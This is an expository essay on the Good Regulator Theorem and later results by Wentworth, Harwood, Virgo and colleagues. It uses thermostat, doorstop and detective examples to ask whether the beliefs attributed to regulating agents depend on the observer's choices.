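# Does an agent really have beliefs if its models are imposed by an observer?

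## Background on regulators, models and observers

A regulator is a system that is coupled to an environment and keeps their joint state within some set of acceptable states. A household thermostat regulates room temperature by switching the heating on when the room falls below a set point and off once the room has warmed. Bodies regulate blood temperature, and autopilots regulate heading. Control theory studies such systems, as does cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and animals. An old question in both fields is whether a system that regulates well needs a model of what it regulates.

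*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the most famous argument that a successful regulator must model what it regulates. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, unquestionably models its environment. Their proof supports much less than this conclusion, which would imply that anything that succeeds in staying alive has something close to beliefs about the world. Later researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from the same idea, but only by bringing in an observer who decides what the system's states are about, so it is unclear whether the resulting beliefs belong to the system at all.

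### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome. The system's state, S, varies at random with fixed probabilities. S and the regulator's action, R, together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S), where ψ is a fixed function. In Conant and Ashby's example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the dynamics of the bird and gun, R covers the events in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. In the proof, a regulator is just its policy P(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state of the system.

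One might expect success to mean that Z lands among the good outcomes, and the paper does begin that way. For the theorem, though, Conant and Ashby switch to the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero when the same outcome occurs every time. An optimal regulator is one whose policy makes H(Z) as small as any policy could. "Optimal" here means steady, and steady need not mean useful: Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats an example of Daniel Scholten's in which a thermostat holds a room at 350°F with near certainty. It scores very well.

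To illustrate the proof, suppose a controller reads a weather sensor outside a building and operates a heater and a fan.

| Weather (S) | Heater on | Fan on | Everything off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | too hot | comfortable | too hot |

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely, and a controller keeps the building comfortable in mild and hot weather but, when it is cold, tosses a coin between running the heater and leaving everything off. The building is then comfortable five times in six and too cold one time in six, so H(Z) is about 0.65 bits. If the controller becomes more likely to run the heater in cold weather, comfort, already the more common outcome, becomes even more common and the entropy falls. It reaches zero when the heater always runs in cold weather.

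Conant and Ashby's main lemma generalises this step. If a policy randomises in a given state between actions that lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more likely lowers the entropy. So in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome.

An optimal regulator can still choose some actions at random. In mild weather the fan and the "off" setting both leave the building comfortable, so choosing between them at random does no harm. Conant and Ashby exclude this with a second requirement, that the regulator not be unnecessarily complex. When several actions would do equally well in a given state, the regulator must always take the same one. Every probability in the policy is then zero or one, so the policy is a function h from S to R. Conant and Ashby prove only that the simplest optimal regulator acts as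 a function of the system's state or, as they put it, that its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

### Where the proof falls short of the title

The table already contains a counterexample to the "every" in the title. One controller runs the heater in cold weather and the fan in hot weather, and tosses a coin between the fan and "off" when it is mild. The building is always comfortable, so H(Z) is zero and no regulator could do better. Yet the controller's action is not a function of the weather, so by Conant and Ashby's standard it is not a model. They concede this in their comments on the theorem, adding that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. But "complex" here only means random, so a controller with a thousand idle parts would count as simple as long as its output never varied for a given state.

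Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove the claim in its title, even in its own terms. They credit two earlier blog posts with pointing this out. In one, from 2016, the mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper's nonstandard notation and unclear hypotheses, so he stated his own guess at the core of the result. In the other, John Wentworth makes a more fundamental criticism.

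Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects to the word "model". The proof requires only that R be a function of S. The identity function meets that requirement, so a device that copies the system's state to its output counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. A constant function meets it too, as Harwood notes. If the building in the table were a deep cellar that stayed at the same temperature in all weather as long as nobody ran the equipment, a controller that did nothing would be optimal and as simple as possible. Its response would be a constant function of the weather and so would meet the requirement, but it would be very strange to call the controller a model of the weather.

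Conant and Ashby introduce the regulator as receiving information about disturbances (the wind, the angle of the bird) by one route or another, but their proof uses P(R|S), a policy that responds directly to the system's state. Wentworth points out that this effectively assumes perfect information, so the proof does not address the problem they set out to solve.

A household thermostat has no sensor for the weather. It responds to the temperature of the room, which is the outcome it regulates. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and distinguished it from cause-controlled regulation, which responds to a disturbance before any error has occurred. A cow does both. Its brain raises heat production if its blood cools, but icy air on the skin triggers the same response before the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby held that their theorem covers both kinds. In the comments under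 Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway argues that thermostats fall outside the theorem's scope, because a thermostat and its room form a closed loop and the theorem's diagram has no loops. Harwood replies that the loop can be unrolled into a chain of time steps, with each temperature affecting the next action. Kennaway rejects this because a room thermostat has no time steps. An ordinary thermostat is therefore at least an awkward example of the theorem, which is why the example above used a weather sensor.

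In his first repair, Wentworth replaces the regulator's input, the system's state S, with another input, X, that determines S. The proof still works, and it now also shows that two inputs that determine the same state must produce the same action, so the regulator behaves as if it had worked out S and then discarded X. Next, he allows X to give imperfect information about S and changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The simplest optimal action then depends on X only through P(S|X), the probability distribution over the system's states given the input. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves that it does.

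These results are about behaviour. Harwood says explicitly that the theorems don't determine a regulator's internal structure, so one that acts as if it had calculated a distribution might be a lookup table that contains no distribution. He also cautions about the word "posterior", the usual name for P(S|X). The word suggests that somebody is updating a belief, but the proof requires only a conditional probability.

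Wentworth's last version does constrain what is inside the regulator. The regulator receives data in two rounds and must store something, M, from the first round until the second arrives. The second round determines which decision problem, or "game", the regulator faces. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and that M contains as little information as optimal play allows. He also assumes that for any two different distributions over S, there is some game in which the best play differs. If two first-round inputs implied different distributions but left the same M, the regulator would play identically in a game where the best play differs, so it would not be playing optimally. If they implied the same distribution but left different Ms, M would contain information that optimal play doesn't need. M must therefore carry exactly the distribution over S that the first-round input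 implies.

The M in Wentworth's theorem has a much better claim to be called a "model", but the theorem requires conditions that a thermostat does not come close to meeting. The theorem also determines M only up to a relabelling. Which distribution a stored state represents therefore depends on how the regulator fills and uses its memory, and nobody could work out the distributions from the stored states alone.

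### Being a model and having one

Part of the trouble is that "model" covers two different relations. One system can *be* a model of another, or it can *have* a model of it. Virgo and colleagues take these terms from *Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018), a paper on the bodily basis of selfhood.

A model is a system that mirrors another system. In the strict version, each state of the original can be translated into a state of the model, and letting the original run for a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then letting the model run for a step. Mathematicians call this translation a homomorphism. It may lose detail, so the model can be a coarse-grained copy. Conant and Ashby give the example of electrons flowing through a net of conducting sheets in a way that matches the flow of underground water in Arizona. The sheets are a model of the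 aquifer, but no one would say they have beliefs about it.

To have a model, a system must have states that encode expectations about something else, and it must update those expectations sensibly as new information comes in. A navigator who works out her position from speed and heading has a model of the ship's course, even though nothing in her head has to move like a ship. Her model can be coherent but wrong, since she may think she is off Portugal when she is off Spain and still reason faultlessly from there.

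Beliefs are associated with having a model rather than being one. Conant and Ashby's theorem is about being a model, and only in a weak sense, because it concerns a function from the system's states to the regulator's actions rather than a copy of the system's dynamics. Even a flawless proof of the claim in their title would therefore not have shown that regulators believe anything. However, the distinction between having and being a model is not entirely clear-cut. Virgo and colleagues classify their own notion as having a model, but remark that it could be classified as "being a model" instead, because on their account the expectations depend on how an external observer chooses to interpret the system's states.

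Researchers in artificial life, who build simple artificial creatures to study living ones, had their own reasons to doubt that regulation requires a model in either sense. Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles whose light sensors drive their wheels directly, so that a vehicle moves towards a lamp or away from it depending on its wiring. Randall Beer evolved small neural networks to control simulated agents, including one that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Virgo and colleagues cite both men's work as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby, because these systems do their tasks with no obvious model. Virgo and colleagues' own theorem accommodates such cases by allowing an observer to interpret any good regulator as having beliefs that it updates, though they acknowledge that the beliefs may be trivial.

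### The observer, and three meanings of "observer-relative"

Ashby would probably not have been surprised to find an interpreting observer in a mathematical theory of control, though one can seem out of place there. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked what it means to call a pendulum a system. He argued that pointing at the object is not enough, because any material thing has endlessly many variables, such as its position, temperature, chemical impurities and surface moisture, and so contains endlessly many possible systems. In his sense, a system is a list of variables that an investigator chooses with some interest in mind. He did not think that any list would serve. The experimenter keeps revising it until the present values of the listed variables determine how they change next, and whether a given list passes that test depends on how the pendulum behaves.

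The 1970 paper shows the same attitude. In it, Conant and Ashby distinguish the regulator as an object from the set of events they study under that name. They also try to define "model" precisely, but concede that a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral can be altered little by little, through stretched relief maps and subway diagrams, into the most abstract correspondences, "without the appearance of any natural boundary dividing model from non-model". They worry that one could make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions.

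Some approaches also require someone to supply the probabilities of the system's states. *The Algorithmic Regulator* does not need them, because its measure of a regulator's "model content" applies to a single regulator and a single world, and depends on how much information their descriptions share. But someone still has to choose where the regulator ends and the world begins.

Observers were part of cybernetics from early on. How much this matters for beliefs depends on what "observer-relative" means. In general, a description is observer-relative if it holds only given some choice by an observer. People who use the phrase may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

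The mildest reading is that the description needs a chosen frame. A train has a speed only relative to something, such as the platform, but once that reference is chosen, an observer can get the speed wrong. Ashby's lists of variables are frames, and so is a decision about what counts as success. In the table above, a controller that is optimal for comfort may be a poor one for the electricity bill. But once someone has picked the outcome to track, it is a fact whether the controller is optimal.

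A second claim is that several descriptions fit equally well. If two suspects both fit all the evidence in a case, the detective cannot tell which of them did it, but it does not follow that neither did, or that the answer depends on the detective's preference. Choosing a frame does not by itself make several descriptions fit equally well, since only one may fit within that frame.

The strongest claim is conventionalism, which holds that no fact about a system makes one attribution of belief correct and its rivals wrong. Attributions are conventions, though the system constrains them. Constellations work the same way. Anyone who draws lines between the stars of Orion has to respect their positions, but no fact about the stars makes the hunter correct and some other figure a mistake.

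Virgo and colleagues accept the first two claims for the beliefs they attribute to regulators. Their position on the third is less clear. They write that it makes little sense to ask, as a question about the system itself, which interpretation of it is correct. They also write that the observer's choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are really there. A conventionalist about constellations could say both things, but so could someone who thinks that beliefs are as real as speeds and that we only need to specify the frame more carefully. To decide between these views, we have to ask whether something about the agent settles what it believes once an observer has said which variables make up the agent and what it is trying to do, or whether the observer has to choose the beliefs as well.

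## The theorem that reads every good regulator as having beliefs

Virgo and colleagues presented their theorem at the Artificial Life conference in October 2025. It shows that if an agent keeps something within bounds, an observer can describe the agent as reasoning about its surroundings. This description doesn't change the agent, so to judge what the beliefs amount to, we need to see exactly where they come in. The mathematics uses only sets and functions, and a two-state controller illustrates nearly all of it.

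### Two machines in a loop

The agent is a machine with a set of internal states, X, and two functions. The readout function, r, gives the action the agent takes in each state. The update function, u, gives the agent's next state, based on its present state and the sensor reading it has just received. The environment is a second machine with its own set of states, Y, and a single function, e. Given the environment's present state and the agent's action, e returns the environment's next state and a sensor reading. Computer scientists call the first kind a Moore machine and the second a Mealy machine, but Virgo and colleagues use the terms only to describe two physical systems that affect each other in discrete time steps, with no randomness in either.

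In each step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent changes in response. If the agent is in state x and the environment is in state y, the pair moves as follows:

(x, y) → (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Nothing else affects the pair, so its present joint state fixes its whole future.

Imagine a room whose temperature is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. Heating raises it by 1 and cooling lowers it by 1, except that it cannot go above 3 or below 0. After each step a sensor reads "low" if the new temperature is 0 or 1 and "high" if it is 2 or 3. The controller heats in state h and cools in state c. A low reading puts it in h and a high reading puts it in c, whatever its previous state. The room and controller have eight joint states, each with exactly one successor.

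| Controller | Temperature | New temperature | Reading | New joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 1 | low | (h, 1) |
| h | 1 | 2 | high | (c, 2) |
| h | 2 | 3 | high | (c, 3) |
| h | 3 | 3 | high | (c, 3) |
| c | 0 | 0 | low | (h, 0) |
| c | 1 | 0 | low | (h, 0) |
| c | 2 | 1 | low | (h, 1) |
| c | 3 | 2 | high | (c, 2) |

### Good sets and regulating sets

The observer defines success by picking a good set, G, of joint states. For example, if temperatures 1 and 2 are comfortable, G contains (h, 1), (h, 2), (c, 1) and (c, 2).

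A system can be in the good set now and leave it at the next step. From (h, 2) the controller heats a room that is already warm enough, and the temperature goes to 3. From (c, 1) it cools the room to 0. The other two joint states, (h, 1) and (c, 2), are safe because each leads to the other, so a system that starts in either one alternates between them forever.

A set of joint states is forward-closed if the system never leaves it after entering. A regulating set, R, is a non-empty, forward-closed set within G. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if at least one such set exists. In the example, the only regulating set is {(h, 1), (c, 2)}. Neither state forms a regulating set alone, because each leads to the other, and any larger set within G would include (h, 2) or (c, 1), which lead directly out of G.

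This definition is easy to satisfy, because it requires only one starting point from which the agent would succeed for ever. The agent need not be likely to start there or able to recover from a disturbance. The heating controller does better than the definition requires, since it reaches its regulating set within two steps from anywhere, as the table shows. But a controller that kept the room comfortable from one exact starting temperature and failed from every other would also be a good regulator.

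### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

Virgo and colleagues define a belief as the set of states that the believer considers possible, with no probabilities attached. The believer is certain if the set has one member, and has ruled nothing out if it contains every state. If the set is empty, the belief is absurd, like believing that 0 = 1, because no state of the world could make it true.

To see how such beliefs should change, imagine a person who knows that the temperature is 0, 1 or 2 and who turns on the heating. Before looking at the sensor, she can work out that the new temperature is 1, 2 or 3. If the sensor then reads "high", she can rule out 1, leaving {2, 3}. If it reads "low", the temperature must be 1. In general, if she starts with belief B, takes action a and receives reading s, her new belief should be

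update(B, a, s) = the set of all states y′ such that, for some y in B, e(y, a) = (y′, s).

This is a counterpart of Bayes' theorem that tracks only what is possible. Virgo and colleagues also allow the reasoner to forget. After the low reading she can justifiably believe that the temperature is exactly 1, but she may settle for "0 or 1" if she doesn't need the extra precision. She is not allowed to rule out anything that the update leaves open.

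The observer now chooses an interpretation map, ψ, which assigns to each internal state x of the agent a set ψ(x) of environment states. It is a consistent belief map if, for every state x and every reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The left side is what a reasoner would conclude if she began with the beliefs attributed to x, took the action the agent takes in x, and received reading s. The right side is the beliefs attributed to the state the agent actually moves into. So the agent must never move into a state whose attributed beliefs exclude something the reasoner would still consider possible. An earlier, probabilistic version from 2021 was stricter because it required the beliefs attributed to the new state to exactly match the result of Bayes' theorem.

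The heating controller cannot be interpreted as believing, in both states, that the room is comfortable, that is, with ψ(h) = ψ(c) = {1, 2}. A reasoner who thought the temperature was 1 or 2 and turned on the heating would expect it to become 2 or 3. Either would give a high reading, so after the reading she would still have to allow for 3. But a high reading puts the controller in c, where, under this interpretation, it rules out 3.

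Suppose instead that ψ(h) = {1} and ψ(c) = {2}. This interpretation is consistent. A reasoner who is certain that the temperature is 1, and who heats the room, expects a temperature of 2 and a high reading. That reading puts the controller in c, where it "believes" 2. A reasoner who is certain that the temperature is 2, and who cools the room, expects a temperature of 1 and a low reading, which puts the controller in h, where it "believes" 1.

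If the reasoner is certain that the reading will be high and it comes out low, the update yields the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the consistency condition allows any belief to follow. Suppose the controller starts in h while the room is at 2. It "believes", wrongly, that the temperature is 1. It heats the room to 3 and gets the high reading it expected, so it now "believes" 2 and is still wrong. It then cools the room to 2, expecting a low reading, but gets a high one. The high reading keeps it in c, where its attributed belief is still 2. That belief is now true, but not because of the consistency condition.

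To apply the consistency condition, the observer picks an attributed model, a machine that the agent is supposed to believe it is connected to, and checks the agent's states against it. This machine doesn't have to be the agent's real environment. Even if the controller were connected to nothing, an observer could consistently interpret it as believing that it was in the room with four temperatures.

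### From regulating sets to beliefs

The successful interpretation of the controller did not have to come from trial and error. Virgo and colleagues obtain one directly from any regulating set. The belief in state x is the set of environment states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

For R = {(h, 1), (c, 2)}, this gives ψ(h) = {1} and ψ(c) = {2}. The joint states form a grid, with a column for each agent state and a row for each environment state. R is a set of squares on the grid, and the belief in x consists of the squares of R in x's column.

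The main technical result, Lemma 3.2, is that R is forward-closed if and only if this ψ is a consistent belief map, with the real environment as the attributed model. Take any agent state x and any environment state y in its column. The agent acts, the environment moves to some y′ and produces a reading s, and the agent moves to u(x, s). If R is forward-closed, y′ must lie in the column of u(x, s). For a given reading s, the set of all y′ that can arise in this way from x's column is exactly update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so this set lies inside ψ(u(x, s)), as consistency requires. The argument works in reverse, so the two conditions are equivalent. The interpretation above on which the controller always believes that the room is comfortable fails because it uses the whole of G in place of R, and G is not forward-closed.

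So far the agent has beliefs but no goals. For these, Virgo and colleagues introduce a normative map, φ, where φ(x) is the set of environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal while it is in state x. The observer reads it off G in the same way:

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

In the example, φ(h) = φ(c) = {1, 2}. An agent is a "subjective good regulator" if it has a consistent belief map, if in every state its belief implies that its goal is satisfied (ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x)), and if in at least one state its belief is not absurd. Because its beliefs update consistently, such an agent can also expect its goal to remain satisfied after it acts, for any reading it considers possible, and at every later step.

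By Theorem 3.4, the two notions of regulation coincide. For any G and R, R is a regulating set for the agent exactly when the ψ and φ read off from R and G make the agent a subjective good regulator. Given the lemma, the proof only requires matching the parts of the two definitions. R is forward-closed when the beliefs are consistent, non-empty when some state has a belief that is not absurd, and contained in G when every belief implies that the goal is satisfied.

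Virgo and colleagues themselves describe the two maps as R and G in disguise. Since the theorem is an equivalence, anyone who knows the two machines, the good set and the regulating set already knows everything in the description of the agent's beliefs and goals. The description might be convenient, but it cannot add any facts about the agent.

The example also shows that the precision and truth of the beliefs depend on the observer's decision to consider only histories inside R. The sensor cannot tell 0 from 1, yet in h the controller "believes" that the temperature is exactly 1. The belief rules out 0 only because a system that starts inside R never gets to 0. The beliefs are true because, while the joint state stays in R, the actual state of the environment is by definition one of the states that R pairs with the agent's. An observer who does not have to read beliefs off R can find other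 consistent belief maps for the same controller.

The observer also does not have to use the real environment as the attributed model. The theorem guarantees only that this choice is available, and a smaller model may work just as well.

### What the theorem gains over Conant and Ashby

Conant and Ashby's proof covers regulators that are optimal and no more complex than necessary. The new theorem requires neither condition. The heating controller makes the room swing between 1 and 2 forever, which could be steadier, but the theorem only requires it to stay within bounds. The theorem also applies to an agent with a thousand idle parts. Such an agent has more internal states, many of which will get the same attributed belief.

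The counterexample to Conant and Ashby's title was a controller that tossed a coin to choose between two equally good actions. Applying the new theorem to this controller takes more care, because the theorem's machines are deterministic. One could make the controller formally deterministic by treating the results of all future tosses as part of the agent's state. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their results to genuinely random systems, though they expect it to be straightforward to extend them to systems that have several possible next states but no probabilities.

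The new theorem also assumes less about what an agent can observe. In Conant and Ashby's proof, the regulator responds directly to the system's state. Wentworth removed that assumption but still required the regulator to act optimally. Virgo and colleagues assume no particular relation between the environment's state and the sensor reading, and the beliefs they attribute to the agent include uncertainty about whatever it hasn't observed.

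Ordinary thermostats fit the older theorem poorly because a thermostat and its room form a loop. The newer theorem starts from that loop. Kennaway's other objection, that a real thermostat has no time steps, still partly applies. Similar machines can be defined in continuous time, but Virgo and colleagues prove their results only for discrete steps.

The last gain concerns living things, which mostly regulate themselves rather than their surroundings. G is a set of joint states, so the observer can define success in terms of the agent alone. Suppose a lizard's goal is to keep its body temperature within limits. While it is within them, the goal is met whatever the surroundings are like, so φ(x) contains every state of the environment. But ψ(x), which is also a set of environment states, may be much smaller. Suppose the lizard has cooled almost to its lower limit and is heading left. It will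 warm up in time if there is a sunny rock on the left, and otherwise it will get too cold. A regulating set can pair this state only with surroundings that have a sunny rock on the left, so an observer who uses that set will say the lizard believes there is one. Virgo and colleagues conclude, as an informal corollary, that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment. They use "have a model" as short for "admit an interpretation that includes one".

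### The internal model principle

Control theory has a better-developed relative of Conant and Ashby's theorem, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. *The Internal Model Principle*, W. M. Wonham's plain-language explanation of the abstract version, gives the usual slogan, which is that any regulator that works by feedback has to contain, as part of its own structure, a model of how its environment changes.

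Suppose a pump keeps the water in a dock level while the tide rises and falls outside, and has settled to the point where it never detects an error, yet always pumps the right amount. Since no outside signal is correcting it, something inside the pump must be cycling in step with the tide. The principle states this reasoning as a theorem.

Before proving the good regulator theorem for embodied agents, the same four researchers had interpreted the internal model principle in terms of beliefs. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) divide the world into an environment that produces disturbances (the tide), a plant that someone wants to control (the water in the dock) and a controller (the pump) that can observe the plant's state in full. They assume that the whole system, wherever it starts, eventually enters the target states and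 stays there. They also assume that from then on the controller runs autonomously, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state.

They prove from these assumptions that the controller is a model of the whole system, including the controller itself, in the strict sense of being a coarse-grained copy. Each state of the whole system corresponds to a state of the controller, and the two evolve in step. To get the traditional conclusion, that the controller is a model of the environment, they must also assume that, once things have settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this assumption hard to motivate. They also point out that the "model" is a map between descriptions of two systems, drawn up by a designer or theorist, so even this theorem does not identify a mechanism inside the controller that does the modelling.

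Baltieri and colleagues derive beliefs by reading the map backwards, from the controller's states to the system's. If several states of the system correspond to one state of the controller, someone who knew only the controller's state would have to regard all of them as possible. The paper takes that set as the controller's belief and proves that beliefs defined this way update consistently. In this setting, then, anything that *is* a model can also be interpreted as *having* one. These beliefs are peculiar, though, because they change over time without taking account of observations, and the beliefs attributed to different controller states never overlap.

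The result depends heavily on the assumption of autonomy. The reasoning behind it is that an error-correcting controller receives a signal only when there is an error, so it should run on its own once there is none. Baltieri and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that many control strategies violate it. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin must keep reacting to the noise. *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, a critique that followed the plain-language explanation, adds that in many real control systems the error never quite reaches zero, so the corrections never stop. The heating controller satisfies the assumption, because it moves to its other state whenever the temperature is 1 or 2. Baltieri and colleagues' result still doesn't cover it, because its sensor does not reveal the exact temperature.

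Autonomy also makes for an odd kind of model. The same critique gives the example of two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. They run in step, so each is a model of the other by the standard of the internal model principle. But if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before.

Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, takes the point further with a rock on a beach. High and low waves alternate at regular intervals. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock then stays put, so its position records whether the first wave was high or low. It also contains a natural clock, such as a pattern of radioactive emission, which records how much time has passed. Together, the position and the clock determine the height of the current wave. Thobani shows that,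 with a suitable grouping of its states, the rock satisfies the principle's criteria for an internal model of the waves, even though it makes no use of this "model" and controls nothing.

Virgo and colleagues assume neither full observation nor autonomy, so their theorem covers detectives as well as clocks. But because it has so few conditions, it also covers things that seem to have no model at all.

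### The doorstop and the detective

Conant and Ashby's theorem already had this problem, since under it an idle controller in a deep cellar counts as a model of the weather. Thobani's example of the same problem is a putter fixed at 63 degrees on a golf green sloped so that every ball rolls into the hole.

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to raise the corresponding objection to their own account. Treated as an agent, a doorstop holding a door open has a single internal state, a single action and a single possible sensor reading. The environment can be arbitrarily complicated, with people, draughts and a heavy door, and the observer can choose a complicated good set. If a regulating set exists, the theorem applies and the doorstop has a consistent belief map.

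The grid has only one column, so R is just a set of environment states, and the doorstop's belief is the whole of R and never changes. Its reasoning would be that the world is in R, that a world in R always stays in R, and that it can therefore keep the same belief. Each step is valid. But all the complexity comes from the environment and the observer's choice of R, and none from the doorstop, which would be in the same state whatever happened around it. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial because the attributed beliefs do not depend in any interesting way on the agent's state. They accept that the theorem permits it but deny that anyone has to take it seriously.

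Conant and Ashby drew the practical lesson from their theorem that designing a regulator has to begin with building a model. The doorstop undermines this lesson too, because nobody would start by modelling a door in order to hold it open.

A detective is a very different case. Suppose there are three suspects, the cook, the butler and the gardener, and success means never charging an innocent person. Before the detective has cleared anyone, a regulating set can pair her state with worlds in which any of the three is guilty. Once she finds that the butler has an alibi, it can pair her new state with just the worlds in which the cook or the gardener is guilty. The state in which she charges the cook can occur only with worlds in which the cook is guilty, since any other pairing would lie outside the good set. The attributed beliefs narrow as she finds clues, and an observer who reads them off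 the regulating set gets something close to what we would ordinarily say she knows. Virgo and colleagues attribute the difference to how "intertwined" the detective is with her environment, since she succeeds through a complicated exchange in which her state and the world's depend on each other.

They place many of the simple creatures of artificial life, including Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's evolved agents, between these extremes. These systems rely partly on their own changing states and partly on how their bodies and surroundings behave anyway, so the models an observer attributes to them may be trivial to varying degrees.

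The heating controller is also an intermediate case. The belief attributed to it changes with its state, from 1 to 2 and back, so the interpretation is not trivial in the way the doorstop's is. But while the system stays in its regulating set, a reasoner with those beliefs would learn nothing from the sensor, because she would correctly predict every reading before it arrived. The readings still affect the controller physically, since it would never switch without them.

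A measure of how far a system is from the doorstop would help. *The Algorithmic Regulator* offers a number based on how much simpler the record of some output is when the regulator is present than when it is absent, and treats a large difference as evidence that the regulator contains a model. But a doorstop would seem to score well on a windy day, because the record of a door that stays open is much simpler than the record of one that keeps swinging. The number also measures only an amount of modelling, so an observer could not use it to determine whether the controller in h believes that the temperature is 1. Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of intertwinedness and say only that there is much more to work out about it. As it stands, the theorem attributes beliefs to the doorstop, the heating controller and the detective in exactly the same way, so any reason to take one set of beliefs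 more seriously than another has to come from outside the theorem.

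## What the observer chooses, and the case that beliefs are conventions

The observer must make six separate decisions before the theorem yields any beliefs. Virgo and colleagues group them under three headings: which system to treat as an agent and where its boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do, and how it manages to do it. The heating controller example shows how much depends on each decision.

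### Six choices

Until now the controller has been the agent, and the room with its sensor has been the environment. An observer could instead treat both together as the agent. The agent would then have eight states, and its environment would have just one, because nothing outside the agent would ever change. Such an agent can't have interesting beliefs about its environment. In particular, it has none about the temperature, which is now one of its own internal variables.

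Even if the boundary stays between the controller and the room, someone has to decide which of the two is the agent. Virgo and colleagues point out that their definition of regulation is otherwise almost symmetrical, so calling the controller the agent is part of the observer's stance. With small changes to the mathematics, the room could be the agent instead. The regulating set pairs temperature 1 with h and temperature 2 with c, so the room "believes" at temperature 1 that the controller is in its heating state and at temperature 2 that it is in its cooling state. This interpretation is as accurate as the original, though it seems unlikely that anyone would want to use it.

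The observer also chooses the good set. Suppose the occupants buy warmer clothes, so that 0, 1 and 2 are all acceptable temperatures. Neither machine has changed, but three more joint states, (h, 0), (c, 0) and (c, 1), are now safe starting points. There are now five regulating sets instead of one, and each gives a different belief map, so the observer has to choose among them too. All five contain (h, 1) and (c, 2), because every history ends up alternating between those two.

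| Joint states in R besides (h, 1) and (c, 2) | Belief in h | Belief in c |
|---|---|---|
| none | exactly 1 | exactly 2 |
| (h, 0) | 0 or 1 | exactly 2 |
| (h, 0), (c, 0) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 |
| (h, 0), (c, 1) | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| (h, 0), (c, 0), (c, 1) | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |

When only 1 and 2 were acceptable, state c meant "exactly 2", but it means "0, 1 or 2" on the largest of the new regulating sets.

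An observer can avoid choosing a regulating set arbitrarily by always using the largest one. Combining regulating sets always gives another regulating set, so once the good set is fixed, the union of them all is the unique largest. It contains every starting point from which the agent would succeed for ever. Virgo and colleagues do not insist on this choice, partly because it may be much easier to prove that some smaller set is a regulating set.

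The largest set also makes the controller look like a rather poor reasoner. Someone who believed that the temperature was 0 or 1, turned on the heating and got a high reading would conclude that it was now exactly 2. The controller moves to c, where on the largest set it "believes" 0, 1 or 2, although the high reading has just excluded 0 and 1. The consistency condition permits this because it lets the reasoner forget what it has learned. The largest set includes 0 and 1 at c because the pair can start in (c, 0) or (c, 1), but it can never enter either state later, since only a high reading puts the controller in c. An observer who wanted sharper beliefs could choose the smallest regulating set instead. This example also has a unique smallest set, though in general there may not be one.

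Even if the observer always chooses the largest set, the beliefs still depend on what the observer counts as success. Accepting 0 has already widened the controller's belief in state c. If every temperature is acceptable, the largest regulating set contains all eight joint states, and the controller rules out nothing in either state. People can therefore change what the controller "believes" by relaxing their standards of comfort, even though the controller itself stays the same.

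The observer must also choose an attributed model. A simple one has two states, cold and warm, with heating leading to warm and cooling leading to cold. The controller then believes "cold" in state h and "warm" in state c, which is consistent. The attributed model need not be about temperature, because the mathematics treats actions and readings only as labels. An observer could attribute a model in which the "heat" signal fills a water tank, the "cool" signal drains it, and the readings indicate whether the water is high or low. In state h, the controller would then believe that the tank was low. The consistency condition doesn't exclude this interpretation, because it doesn't depend on what the signals actually control or what the readings actually measure.

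The observer's remaining choice is the interpretation map. When the attributed model is the real room, choosing a map amounts to choosing a forward-closed set (Lemma 3.2), so the options are easy to count. The controller has 26 consistent belief maps about the room. One gives it absurd beliefs in both states. The other 25 include the five in the table, and the good set excludes the remaining 20 only because they allow for a temperature of 3. There are further maps for other attributed models.

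### Why the existence of an interpretation shows so little

One of the 25 maps assigns total uncertainty to both states, so the controller always believes that the temperature is 0, 1, 2 or 3. An analogous map is consistent for any agent and any attributed model, because consistency requires only that the agent never rule out something a reasoner would leave open, and a totally uncertain agent rules out nothing. Even a brick has a consistent belief map about the stock market, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has such a map.

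Good regulation requires more than this, because the agent's beliefs must imply that its goal is satisfied. A totally uncertain agent meets that condition only if every possible state of the environment would satisfy the goal. So the theorem does connect one kind of interpretation with a real achievement, keeping within bounds.

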